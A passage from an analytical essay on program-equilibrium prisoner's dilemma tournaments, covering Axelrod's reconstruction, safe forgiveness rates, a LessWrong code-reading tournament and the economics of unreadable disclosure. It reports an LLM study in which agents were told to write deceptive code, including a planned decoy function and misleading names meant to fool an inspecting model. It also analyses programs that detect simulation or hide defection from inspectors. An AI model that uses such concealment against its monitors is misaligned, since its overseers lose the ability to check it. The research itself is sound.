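Neither program did well overall. TRANQUILIZER finished 27th and TESTER 46th, and each outscored tit for tat against fewer than a third of the entries. They gained points from lenient programs but lost more to programs that retaliated. Whether probing raises a program's score depends on how common exploitable opponents are. A similar entry, by Leyland, finished 49th but scored 90 points more than tit for tat against one opponent. Axelrod estimated that it would have won if opponents of that type had carried five times as much weight.

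### The reconstruction of the second tournament

The original results came from a single run, and chance affected many of the matches. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving Fortran programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat still had the highest average score, but it won only about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which originally came third, won about 31%.

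TESTER moved up from 46th to 36th, so Axelrod's ranking had somewhat understated how well probing worked. More than half the field still scored higher. The original runner-up fell the furthest, to 12th. Knight and colleagues found and corrected a bug in its code, but they don't know whether the bug affected the 1980 results.

The reconstruction also supports Axelrod's view that the probing entries largely determined how well the forgiving ones did. He had found that a program's scores against five opponents, including TESTER and TRANQUILIZER, accounted for about 98% of the variation in overall scores, and the figure in the reconstruction was about 96%. Nobody can check the first tournament this way because its code is lost. When Knight tried to recreate that tournament, a different entry won.

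Knight and colleagues then gave every move a 1% chance of being reversed. Tit for tat fell to 28th, as expected for a strategy that copies mistakes. Tit for two tats also fell, to 38th. Forgiveness is supposed to help when mistakes occur, but the programs that exploit it were still competing. The winner, originally 47th, cooperated in 61% of rounds, compared with an average of 65%. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, since many authors would have written different programs if they had known about the errors.

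In an error-free tournament of 272 strategies, Borufsen's entry ranked highest of the original entries, at 16th, and tit for tat came 57th. Machine learning had produced 11 of the top 15. These programs cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker strategies, so exploitation can improve a program's score if it targets the right opponents. In a post about the project, Knight (2025) argues that Axelrod's field was unusually well suited to tit for tat and that generalizing from it is a mistake.

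### How often tit for tat can forgive

Generous tit for tat cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it forgives a defection with probability p by cooperating anyway. Knight and colleagues credit it to Nowak and Sigmund's *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992). Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) had already studied how much generosity is best. In a long match, two kinds of exploiter determine how large p can safely be.

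An occasional defector defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The defection earns T instead of R, a gain of 2. In the next round, generous tit for tat retaliates with probability 1 − p, and the exploiter, who is now cooperating, gets S instead of R. The expected loss is 3(1 − p). After that, both players cooperate again. The defection does not pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − p)(R − S), or equivalently p ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

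With the usual payoffs, the limit is 1/3.

A constant defector never goes back to cooperating. From the second round on, it gets T with probability p and P otherwise. This does not pay if

pT + (1 − p)P ≤ R, or equivalently p ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Here the limit is 1/2, so the largest safe p is 1/3, the smaller of the two numbers. Axelrod-Python's *overview of strategies* defines generous tit for tat with the same formula. More complicated patterns of defection do no better. A run of several defections gains 2 at the start and loses 3(1 − p) at the end, and each extra defection in between earns at most 3 if p is no more than 1/2.

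| Chance of forgiveness p | Exploiter who defects every second round | Exploiter who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.88 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.63 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

Tit for two tats is safe from the constant defector, which gets only 1 a round after its first two defections. But it forgives every isolated defection, so an exploiter that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 4 a round, the same as at p = 1. Axelrod proved that a strategy that never defects first can be stable only if it has some chance of retaliating against the first defection, because otherwise an opponent could gain by defecting once. Unlike generous tit for tat, tit for two tats doesn't meet this condition.

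The safe amount of forgiveness is already enough to repair most mistakes. The next table compares four strategies, first when each plays a copy of itself in a long match with a 1% chance of error in every move, and then against the best possible exploiter in a match without errors:

| Strategy | Average against a copy, with errors | Best exploiter's average, without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 3 |
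| Generous tit for tat, p = 1/3 | 2.97 | 3 |
| Tit for two tats | 2.99 | 4 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 5 |

An exploiter who averages 3 points a round gains nothing, since cooperating earns the same. Tit for two tats scores only 0.02 more against a copy of itself than generous tit for tat does, but it lets an exploiter earn an extra point per round. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin to Axelrod's field, generous tit for tat with p = 0.33 finished third with 2.819 points a round, and tit for tat finished fourth with 2.812. The difference is small, but their tournament had no errors, which forgiveness helps players recover from.

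### The same limits in one-shot program games

The limit for a constant defector, (R − P)/(T − P), is also the limit on leniency toward hidden defectors, because p and the leniency rate g are both the chance that a defector gets T instead of P.

The occasional defector's limit does not apply to a hidden defector, which gains nothing by holding back. If it cooperated some of the time, the inspector couldn't see this and would still cooperate with probability g, so each act of cooperation would only lower the hidden defector's own payoff. S matters in the repeated game because an occasional defector has to risk getting it to restore cooperation, a risk that a hidden defector never takes.

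The ε-grounded fair bot, which cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies its simulated opponent's move, must stay within both limits. If the opponent defects with probability q, an independent simulation of it also defects with probability q, so the bot defects with probability (1 − ε)q.

Suppose q is small. Compared with always cooperating, the opponent gains T − R in the fraction q of games in which it defects. In a fraction (1 − ε)q of games, the bot defects and the opponent loses R − S. Both events happen in the same game so rarely that the overlap barely matters. Defecting at a low rate therefore does not pay if

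T − R ≤ (1 − ε)(R − S), or equivalently ε ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The limit is the same as for the occasional defector, with ε in place of p. With the usual payoffs, an opponent that defects with probability q averages 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q², so defecting never raises its average when ε is at most 1/3. A bot with ε = 0.4 would be safe from a program that always defects, which averages 2.6, but not from one that defects a sixth of the time. That program averages 3.017, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, so cooperation is no longer the best response.

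The payoffs determine which limit is stricter. The occasional defector's limit is lower when T + S is greater than R + P, as it is here. The limits are the same when the two sums are equal, as they are for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so Oesterheld's maximum ε of 2/3 for that game applies to both kinds of defector.

The formulas match because the bot's simulation serves the same purpose as memory in a repeated game. Generous tit for tat responds to a defection in the previous round, and the bot responds to one in a simulated run. Exploiters of either strategy can't prevent the response by choosing when to defect, but a hidden defector can prevent it because its code keeps the inspector from detecting any defection.

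### No later round

Deterrence in the repeated game depends on future rounds. Let w be the probability that another round follows. Retaliation then requires both that another round takes place and that generous tit for tat doesn't forgive, so the limits become

w(1 − p) ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) and w(1 − p) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Setting p to zero gives the conditions that Axelrod proved for ordinary tit for tat. With the usual payoffs, their right-hand sides are 2/3 and 1/2, so tit for tat is stable only if w is at least 2/3. Axelrod set w at 0.99654 for the second tournament, so the largest safe p is about 0.33. If w were 0.8, the largest safe p would be 1/6.

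In a one-shot game w is zero, so retaliation cannot deter anyone. The game resembles the last round of a repeated match, except that the players can read each other's code. The only risk to a defector is what the inspector discovers before acting, which hard-to-analyze code is written to control. The victim learns of the defection from its payoff, when it is too late to respond.

An exploited lenient inspector also loses more than exploited generous tit for tat. If p is just above 1/3, the best exploiter defects every second round, and generous tit for tat's average drops from 3 to about 2.17. It gets 0 when the exploiter defects, but averages 4.33 in the next round because it retaliates two times in three. A lenient inspector just above its own limit drops from 3 to about 0.5.

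### Chance errors and deliberate ones

Errors in the repeated game happen by chance, at a rate the players don't control, so a player can separate mistakes from exploitation by counting defections. In 200 rounds with a 1% error rate, an honest partner makes two mistakes on average, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in 20,000. A player could forgive the first nine defections and defect permanently after the tenth. An exploiter would gain about 18 points from the nine forgiven defections, on top of the 600 that full cooperation earns. TESTER and TRANQUILIZER would use up their forgiven defections well before the game ended.

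Borufsen's entry used a similar idea. It played tit for tat, but cooperated once after three rounds of mutual defection and broke up long exchanges in which the two players took turns defecting. These patterns are typical of an accident that neither player wanted. To limit the risk of being forgiving, it checked every 25 rounds how often its opponent had cooperated, and it stopped cooperating with programs that seemed random or mostly uncooperative.

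An inspector in a one-shot game has only one inconclusive inspection to judge by. It also can't treat inconclusive inspections as accidents that occur at a known rate, because the opponent's author decides whether the inspection fails. If inspectors become more lenient because most unreadable programs have been honest, more authors will have a reason to write unreadable defectors, and the past rate will no longer be a good guide. Similarly, Axelrod's report that forgiveness would have won his first tournament encouraged some entrants to exploit it in the second.

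### Exploiters that can read code

Exploitation was also less profitable in Axelrod's tournaments than it would be in a program game. TESTER did poorly because it had to defect against every opponent to find out which were forgiving. This lowered its score by only a point against tit for tat, but against a program that never forgives, TESTER would average about 1 point a round for the rest of the match. A defector that reads its opponent's code can skip the test. It could alternate between defecting and cooperating against tit for two tats, for an average of 4 points a round, and cooperate with tit for tat for 3, without provoking either. The many retaliators in Axelrod's tournaments protected the forgiving entries by making exploitation unprofitable overall, but strict inspectors in a program game do not protect lenient ones in this way.

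A lenient program therefore has to be safe whatever other programs are in the field. Random forgiveness can make it safe even when the opponent has read the code. Generous tit for tat with p = 1/3 remains safe when p is public, because an exploiter who knows p still can't predict which defections it will forgive. The same is true of an inspector with a leniency rate of at most 1/2, if the opponent can't predict its random draws and could have submitted a legible cooperator instead.

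## What happened when readable programs were actually played?

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. Unlike the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, the entries could read each other's code.

Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "cooperate" or "defect". Every program played every other program once. Defecting on a cooperator earned 3 points, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and cooperating with a defector 0. Programs could run their opponent's code, set timers and draw random numbers.

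A program that crashed, ran out of time or returned anything else was scored as a third result, "Other". It received what it would have earned by cooperating, and its opponent received what it would have earned against a defector. Mennen chose these payoffs so that nobody would gain by failing to answer or by making another program fail. They also made delay unprofitable, because a slow defector that made its inspector run out of time earned 1 point, the same as for mutual defection, instead of 3.

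### Luck in a single run

There were 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by entrants calling themselves rpglover64 (38) and THE BLACK KNIGHT (36). All three programs ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. Sy's defected 80% of the time, and the other two chose between the actions with equal probability.

This looks like a poor result for reading code, but the tournament was run only once and luck played a large part. Three entrants submitted programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28 although they behaved identically. A forum member later ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

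| Entrant | What the program did | Official score | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators, defected on everyone else after a delay | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Defected in every match | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent and tried to trick other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
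| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, 50:50 | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, 50:50 | 38 | 32.0 |
| itaibn | Chose at random, with somewhat obfuscated code | 34 | 28.4 |
| Three entrants | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched its opponent's code for certain words | 20 | 24.2 |

Over many runs, the two best programs almost always defected. Selbram had not intended this and had expected much more mutual cooperation. Selbram's program was supposed to check that its opponent could reproduce its own source code correctly, then copy what the opponent did in simulation.

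### What the inspectors did when inspection failed

At least seven of the 21 programs, the four random ones and the three unconditional cooperators, did not inspect their opponents. Most of the others ran the opponent's code, often against a simple test program. Running the code works badly on random programs, and selbram thought this weakness, with some luck, had put them on top.

Several simulators had a strict default. They timed the simulation and defected if it took too long. The entrants' accounts do not describe any program that cooperated after an unfinished simulation.

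The closest thing to a lenient inspector was SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which searched the opponent's code for certain words instead of predicting its behaviour. It cooperated if the code contained "quine", the term for a program that reproduces its own source, or if it contained neither "eval" nor "thread". A one-line program that always defects would have passed this check. The bot finished last both in the official run and on average.

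### Delay, size and behaviour under test

No entry is known to have profited from code that was hard to analyze. Some entrants tried related tricks, and the most successful relied on programs that behaved differently when tested.

Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting. Any inspector that ran it twice without a timer would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of 1. Quinn expected such inspectors to defect anyway and added the delay to lower their scores, not to win their cooperation. The delay may have backfired, because one program that timed out against Quinn's had cooperated with selbram's, which defected against everyone. If that program would also have cooperated with a faster version of Quinn's, the delay lowered Quinn's score by 2 points.

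Another forum member suggested idling for almost the full ten seconds before defecting. Others pointed out that this would gain little, because a program earns at most 1 point against an opponent that fails to answer.

Quinn did better with a different trick. Quinn's program cooperated with unconditional cooperators to try to fool inspectors that test how an opponent treats one. It lost 3 points this way, because it earned 2 points instead of 3 against each of the three unconditional cooperators that had entered. But the average scores imply that about ten of its 20 opponents cooperated with it, compared with about eight for selbram's program, and the two extra cooperators were worth 4 points. This fits the weakness described earlier in tests against naive programs.

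BloodyShrimp credited many successful defections to a "detect-size-changes exploit", apparently a way to detect that a simulator had altered the code it was running. If so, the program gained by acting differently under simulation, although the exploit also led to some mutual defections. Itaibn's random program was the only entry that other participants described as obfuscated, and it had a lower average score than the two programs that openly chose at random.

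Hiding defection was hardly necessary against these opponents. Selbram's program always defected, and its 34 points in the official run mean that seven opponents cooperated with it. Five of them would have cooperated even with a one-line program that always defected, and a sixth was Sy's random program. Only the seventh was misled by how selbram's program behaved in simulation.

### Simulation over 100 rounds

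In a 2014 tournament on the same forum, programs played matches of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Programs could simulate their opponents but not read their code, so unreadable code did not help. A program could still try to outlast a simulation or detect one.

One entry, DMRB, was lenient when a simulation didn't finish. It ran its opponent under a time limit against a test program designed to make simulators time out. If the opponent timed out, DMRB treated it as a simulator and played tit for tat, which begins by cooperating. An opponent written to stall could exploit this to gain 2 extra points in the first round, but DMRB would then retaliate, which is impossible in a one-shot game.

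TwoFacedTitBot tried to detect whether it was inside a simulation. If the check indicated a simulation, it cooperated. Otherwise it played tit for tat and defected in the last round. That defection could gain at most 2 points in a match where full cooperation earned 300. Its author suspected that the program did fairly well mainly because it was so similar to tit for tat.

Planning to defect in the last round could also lose points. DMRB defected in the final round against opponents that it classified as non-simulators. Another entry, SimpleTFTSeerBot, simulated the final round, found that DMRB would defect, and defected from the start. Mutual defection for the whole match earns each player 100 points, so DMRB lost about 200 points by planning a defection that would have gained it 2.

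### How well language models read strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how reliably an inspector can judge unfamiliar code, which neither tournament did. Their inspectors were large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the Axelrod-Python library, averaging 76 lines each, and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran each strategy to check the prediction.

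They presented the code in three forms. The first was the original. The second, called masked, had no comments and used uninformative class names. In the third, called obfuscated, they replaced the names of all classes, functions, variables and parameters with meaningless strings. These are the results for six of the twelve models, with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
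|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Obfuscation lowered the stronger models' scores by less than five percentage points, but it lowered those of the two weakest in the table by about ten and thirteen. For some models, reasoning mattered more than the names in the code. Mistral Small scored 40.2% on the original code when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned first. The models also made more mistakes on the 85 strategies that use randomness.

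This obfuscation was mild. Renaming variables leaves every branch and loop in place, and it does not affect an inspector that runs the code. The test did not include long computations with no known shortcut, or strategies written to fool the model reading them.

The accuracy figures therefore do not measure the chance of catching a hidden defector. With the usual payoffs, and if hiding doesn't lower the defector's payoff, full leniency is safe when that chance is at least one half, but 84% accuracy doesn't show that this condition is met. The 84% is an average over cooperative and uncooperative strategies that nobody had adapted to the inspector. A defector's author could show drafts to the same model and submit one that it misjudges. Newer models would probably score higher on the original test, but the author could use a newer model too.

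### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write the programs. Two agents, both based on Kimi K2, played ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each match, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and the full record of play. It then wrote a new program, which received the opponent's current code as text.

The researchers gave the agents one of three goals: to maximize their score, to maximize it cooperatively, or to maximize it using deception where that helped. They told the deceptive agents that an opponent would read their code, and that they could mislead the opponent through the code's logic or presentation. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses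 2.

Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each program contained a feint, meaning that it seemed designed mainly to mislead. Only the deceptive agents used feints regularly. The judge also had each agent's plan in ordinary English, so it could recognize a feint that the code alone would not reveal.

The deceptive agents did not score substantially more than their opponents in either game. They took some points from the cooperative agents, but so did agents told only to maximize their score.

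In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to hide that its program looked one move ahead. It planned to include a decoy function that resembled a simple rule, give harmless names to the functions the program actually used, and add a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program followed little of this plan. It had no decoy or comment, and the loop that simulated the opponent's reply was easy to see. The instructions for writing the code had banned comments, which ruled out that part of the plan.

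The agents did not make their code steadily harder to read either. In the prisoner's dilemma, two standard measures of complexity fell from match to match as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Complexity rose in the Coin Game, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute to the difficulty of planning moves on a grid. In both games, the programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. By then, the agents were adapting to each other between matches, so they had less reason to hide anything from the opposing program's inspection.

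In a separate experiment, more relevant to the question of defaults, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. They suggested treating very long and complex code with caution and, if the analysis was inconclusive, falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat, cooperating in the first round, or defecting if unsure. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But both sides had received the same instructions and neither was trying to exploit the other, so the experiment did not test whether these defaults were safe.

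### Acting on partial information

The programs in these contests had full access to their opponents, at least by simulation. In the experiment whose thresholds appeared earlier, Duclaux and colleagues instead gave each program a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. They took some of their programs from Mennen's tournament, probably including DBot, EBot and OBot, whose letters match the labels of three entries.

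In one version of the experiment, the probabilities depended on how many of the eight programs the real opponent and each candidate would treat differently. Suppose that each difference divides a candidate's weight by three, and that one DUPOC receives a signal about another. The weights then give these probabilities:

| Possible opponent | Differences from DUPOC | Probability | Would DUPOC cooperate with it? |
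|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 0 | 71.9% | Yes |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 8.0% | Yes |
| OBot | 2 | 8.0% | No |
| CUPOD | 2 | 8.0% | No |
| DefectBot | 3 | 2.7% | No |
| EBot | 4 | 0.9% | No |
| CooperateBot | 5 | 0.3% | Yes |
| DBot | 5 | 0.3% | No |

The probabilities of acceptable opponents add up to 80.2%. If the required probability α is 0.8, both DUPOCs cooperate. If the signal were slightly less precise, or α were 0.9, both would defect, although neither program's real behaviour had changed.

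This is why cooperation appears so abruptly. At α = 0.8, with signals based on actions, every equilibrium is mutual defection when the signals remove 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one however much the signals reveal. Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as collusion between AI agents, so they consider a high threshold desirable.

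The cautious rule also weakens DUPOC's guarantee. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector when it has the full source code, but with partial information it may do so because it assigns most of the probability to cooperators. A proof about those likely opponents doesn't protect it from a defector that produces the same signal. However, programs in this experiment could not choose a misleading signal, since the signals came from their true actions or code.

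### What a small contest can measure

A single contest can show that a trick works. Quinn's program, for example, showed that good behaviour in a test can fool some inspectors. A contest is much less informative about tricks that nobody used, because the entrants may have lacked the time or skill to try them. Several of Mennen's entrants were new to Scheme. One inspector crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code, and another entrant removed most of a program's features shortly before submitting it because the features did not work reliably.

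The prize of half a bitcoin for the highest scorer in a single run also changed the game. It favoured programs with unpredictable scores over programs with a slightly better average. It also gave entrants a reason to lower a rival's score, as Quinn's delay was meant to do, even when this earned them nothing directly. Neither incentive exists in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where players care only about their own payoffs.

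Hidden defectors had almost nothing to exploit in 2013, because most careful simulators defected when time ran out, and the rules treated any other timeout as a defection when scoring the opponent. The lack of successful hiding that year is therefore not evidence that leniency is safe. A direct test would need lenient inspectors with published budgets, defectors written to exploit them, and honest programs that also exceed those budgets. It would also have to repeat each match many times and reward authors for their average payoff instead of their rank.

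## Can a hidden defector be told apart from an honest complex program?

An inspection that ends without an answer shows that the opponent is hard to analyze, but not why. The inspector's best default then depends on how many hard-to-analyze opponents are hidden defectors. The model below is new and needs only the four payoffs.

Suppose a share q of the unreadable programs are hidden defectors. The rest are honest complex programs, which read the inspector's default and return it, so they cooperate with a lenient inspector and defect on a strict one. A strict inspector gets P from both kinds. A lenient one gets R from the honest programs and S from the hidden defectors. Leniency therefore pays if

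(1 − q)R + qS > P, or equivalently q < (R − P)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lenient inspector breaks even when 2/3 of the unreadable programs it meets are hidden defectors. It should therefore be lenient even if 60% of them will cheat it, because it then averages 1.2 instead of the 1 it would get by being strict. Leniency gains it 2 from each honest program and loses it only 1 to each hidden defector. If the payoff for being cheated were −3 instead of 0, the break-even share would fall to 1/3.

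### When authors can choose to hide

The share q changes because lenient inspectors give authors a reason to write hidden defectors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 authors can only write honest complex programs. Each of the other 900 chooses between a legible cooperator, which earns 3, and a hidden defector, which earns 1 + 4g, where g is the share of inspectors who are lenient.

If every inspector is lenient, hiding earns 5 and authors switch to it. Once more than 200 have switched, hidden defectors make up over two thirds of the unreadable programs, and inspectors do better by becoming strict. If more than half the inspectors become strict, hiding earns less than 3 and authors switch back. Neither group gains by switching when 200 authors hide and half the inspectors are lenient. There are then two hidden defectors for each honest complex program, and the honest program earns 2 instead of 3.

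| Situation | Hidden defectors | Honest complex program earns | Inspectors' average over all 1,000 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspectors lenient, nobody hides | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| All inspectors strict | 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Half the inspectors lenient, authors free to hide | 200 | 2 | 2.4 |
| All inspectors lenient, all 900 hide | 900 | 3 | 0.3 |

Only the third row is stable. Inspectors as a group would do better if all of them were strict, but then nobody would hide, so the first inspector to become lenient would get 3 instead of 1 from every honest complex program. Nobody would hide either if inspectors could agree to keep the lenient share just under one half, which is also the safe limit on a single program's leniency rate. Inspectors would then average almost 2.9, and honest complex programs would still get almost 2.

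Raising the temptation payoff, T, does not add hidden defectors. With T at 9, the balance still has two hidden defectors for every honest complex program, because the inspector's choice does not depend on T. But only a quarter of the inspectors are lenient, and the honest programs earn 1.5. The balance also requires enough authors who can hide. If there were only 150, hidden defectors would make up 60% of the unreadable programs, every inspector would stay lenient, and each hidden defector would earn 5 with T at 5.

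In the model, a program is unreadable either to every inspector or to none. If authors could hide only from lenient inspectors, more of them would hide until no inspector was lenient. Drawing each inspector's default privately at random would prevent authors from targeting the lenient ones, but honest programs also need to know the inspector's default to return it.

### Evidence about why the code is hard to read

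An inspector can use a further test to decide which unreadable programs to treat leniently. Suppose 80% of unreadable programs are hidden defectors (odds of 4:1), which is too many to be lenient with all of them. Suppose also that honest complex programs pass the test 90% of the time and hidden defectors pass it 30% of the time. A pass then divides the odds by three, to 4:3, so about 57% of the programs that pass are still hidden defectors. That is below the break-even share, so the inspector should be lenient with them.

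The test stops working if people who write hidden defectors can run it on their drafts. Once every hidden defector passes, a pass slightly raises the odds of defection, to about 4.4 to 1, because some honest programs still fail. A useful test therefore has to measure something that a defector cannot easily imitate.

### Honest programs without a short proof

The length of the shortest proof doesn't distinguish a hidden defector from an honest complex program. For example, CupodTrollBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD(k). Against DUPOC(k), its search for such a proof fails because DUPOC is not CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

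Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would also establish, in about k symbols, that the proof system has no contradiction of about that length. The open question about Con(n) is whether a proof that short exists. If it does, both programs cooperate and get 3 each. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and gets 5, while CupodTrollBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues analyzed twelve programs, and the outcomes of 9 of the 78 possible pairings depend on questions of this kind.

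CupodTrollBot could avoid the difficulty by comparing the two programs' texts directly. The comparison would stop at the first difference, and its record would be a short proof that the texts differ. CupodTrollBot is also not a true reciprocator, since it cooperates with programs that always defect.

PrudentBot is a better example, because a programmer could not remove its search without also removing its safeguard. The bounded version in Duclaux and colleagues' library cooperates if it can prove, within its budget, that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against an always-defector. When PrudentBot meets its own copy, the second condition is true only because the copy, facing an always-defector, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and finds none. Each PrudentBot therefore has to prove that the other's search fails. If that proof fits within the budget, both cooperate.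 Otherwise both defect, even though neither is hiding anything.

The symmetry that settled the match between DUPOC and CUPOD also shows that the problem is more general. Swapping C and D in CupodTrollBot gives its mirror image, a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent is exactly DUPOC(k). This program defects against CUPOD(k). By the symmetry theorem, CUPOD can prove that defection within its budget exactly when DUPOC can prove CupodTrollBot's cooperation within the same budget. So in this proof system, if CupodTrollBot is too hard for DUPOC to verify, its mirror image is a hidden defector that exploits CUPOD. The same is true of any other honest program that is too hard for DUPOC to verify.

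### What buyers infer from silence

Economists have studied a similar inference in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

Suppose that quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, that sellers can prove their quality at no cost, and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 5.5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more would gain by proving it. The average quality of the remaining silent sellers would be 3, so those at 4 and 5 would disclose too. The average would then fall to 2 and then to 1.5, until every seller had disclosed except the worst, who would gain nothing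 by it. Economists call this unraveling.

A strict inspector treats unreadable code the same way. The inference would be correct if every honest author could write legible code, since only a defector would then have a reason to submit anything else. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) models a company whose managers may or may not have received information. Managers who have received none cannot prove it, so investors cannot be sure that silence means bad news, and managers with bad news can pass for managers with no information.

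In the example with ten quality levels, suppose a tenth of the sellers at every level cannot prove their quality. Unraveling then stops early. Buyers pay 2.93 for a silent seller's product, and sellers at levels 1 and 2 stay silent by choice. If half the sellers cannot prove their quality, buyers pay 4.64, and sellers at levels 1 to 4 stay silent by choice. Low-quality sellers gain more from silence when more sellers have an innocent reason for it.

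Honest complex programs are like the sellers in the example who cannot disclose. But sellers cannot change the quality of their products, so buyers who interpret silence generously only lose some money on bad products that would exist anyway. The author of a hidden defector could have written a cooperator instead, and treating unreadable code generously gives authors a reason to write defectors.

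### An experiment with complex reports

Unraveling also requires recipients to be sceptical enough. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested whether this holds when senders must tell the truth but can make it hard to understand.

Their main experiment had 294 participants in 29 sessions of 30 rounds. In each round, the computer paired participants at random, one as sender and one as receiver. It showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. The sender then chose a report length between 1 and 20, and the computer generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A report of length 1 was therefore the secret number itself. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number.

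Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and both knew this. After each round, both learned the secret number, the report length and the guess. The theory predicts that senders will use simple reports for every number above 1 if long reports create enough uncertainty.

Senders did not behave this way. The average report had 9.7 numbers, and fewer than half of the reports had five or fewer. Senders mostly revealed good news and buried bad news:

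| Secret number | What senders did |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | More than 72% used at least 15 numbers, and a majority used all 20 |
| 4 to 7 | About a third used at least 15 numbers, even in the second half of the session |
| 9 or 10 | More than 72% used five numbers or fewer, and a majority used just one |

Complexity was profitable because receivers trusted it too much. On average, they guessed too high when the secret number was low or in the middle of the range, and they still did so in the second half of the session. Immediate and repeated feedback did not bring participants close to the unraveling prediction, although the same kind of feedback had done so in an earlier experiment where senders could stay silent.

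Jin and colleagues trace the mistake to two sources. About 13% of participants were naive about strategy, meaning they overestimated the numbers behind complex reports. About 34% were overconfident, meaning they overestimated how well they had done on an addition test. A statistical model that included only the naive receivers did not reproduce the high guesses for middle numbers, but one that also included the overconfident receivers did.

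Overconfidence can mislead even a receiver who knows that senders usually use complex reports to hide low numbers. Someone who quickly adds 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect an arithmetic mistake, because senders with a 7 seldom send such long reports. The same reasoning applies to an inspector whose verdicts are uncertain. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of cooperators and 80% of defectors, and 90% of the complex programs it inspects are defectors. When it classifies a complex program as a cooperator, it is wrong about 69% of the time.

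Senders in the experiment had no honest reason to be complex, since every one of them could have sent a single number. Full scepticism would have been correct, but receivers were not sceptical enough. Someone writing an inspector faces a harder problem, because some unreadable programs are honest and full scepticism would also be a mistake. But if they misjudge q as these receivers misjudged reports, they will choose a default that is too lenient.

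### Tampering with every document open

The receivers could have solved their problem with a calculator, but *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a case where no realistic amount of computing would help buyers, even though they can see exactly what they are buying.

In their example, a seller holds loans in N classes, such as loans from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class has an even chance of defaulting. Some classes are lemons, in which every loan defaults. The seller knows which classes are lemons, while buyers know only that there are between 0 and 2n of them. The seller has too many loans to bundle into a single product, so it creates M products, each backed by D loans from different classes. A product pays a fixed amount unless the number of defaults exceeds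 a threshold somewhat above D/2.

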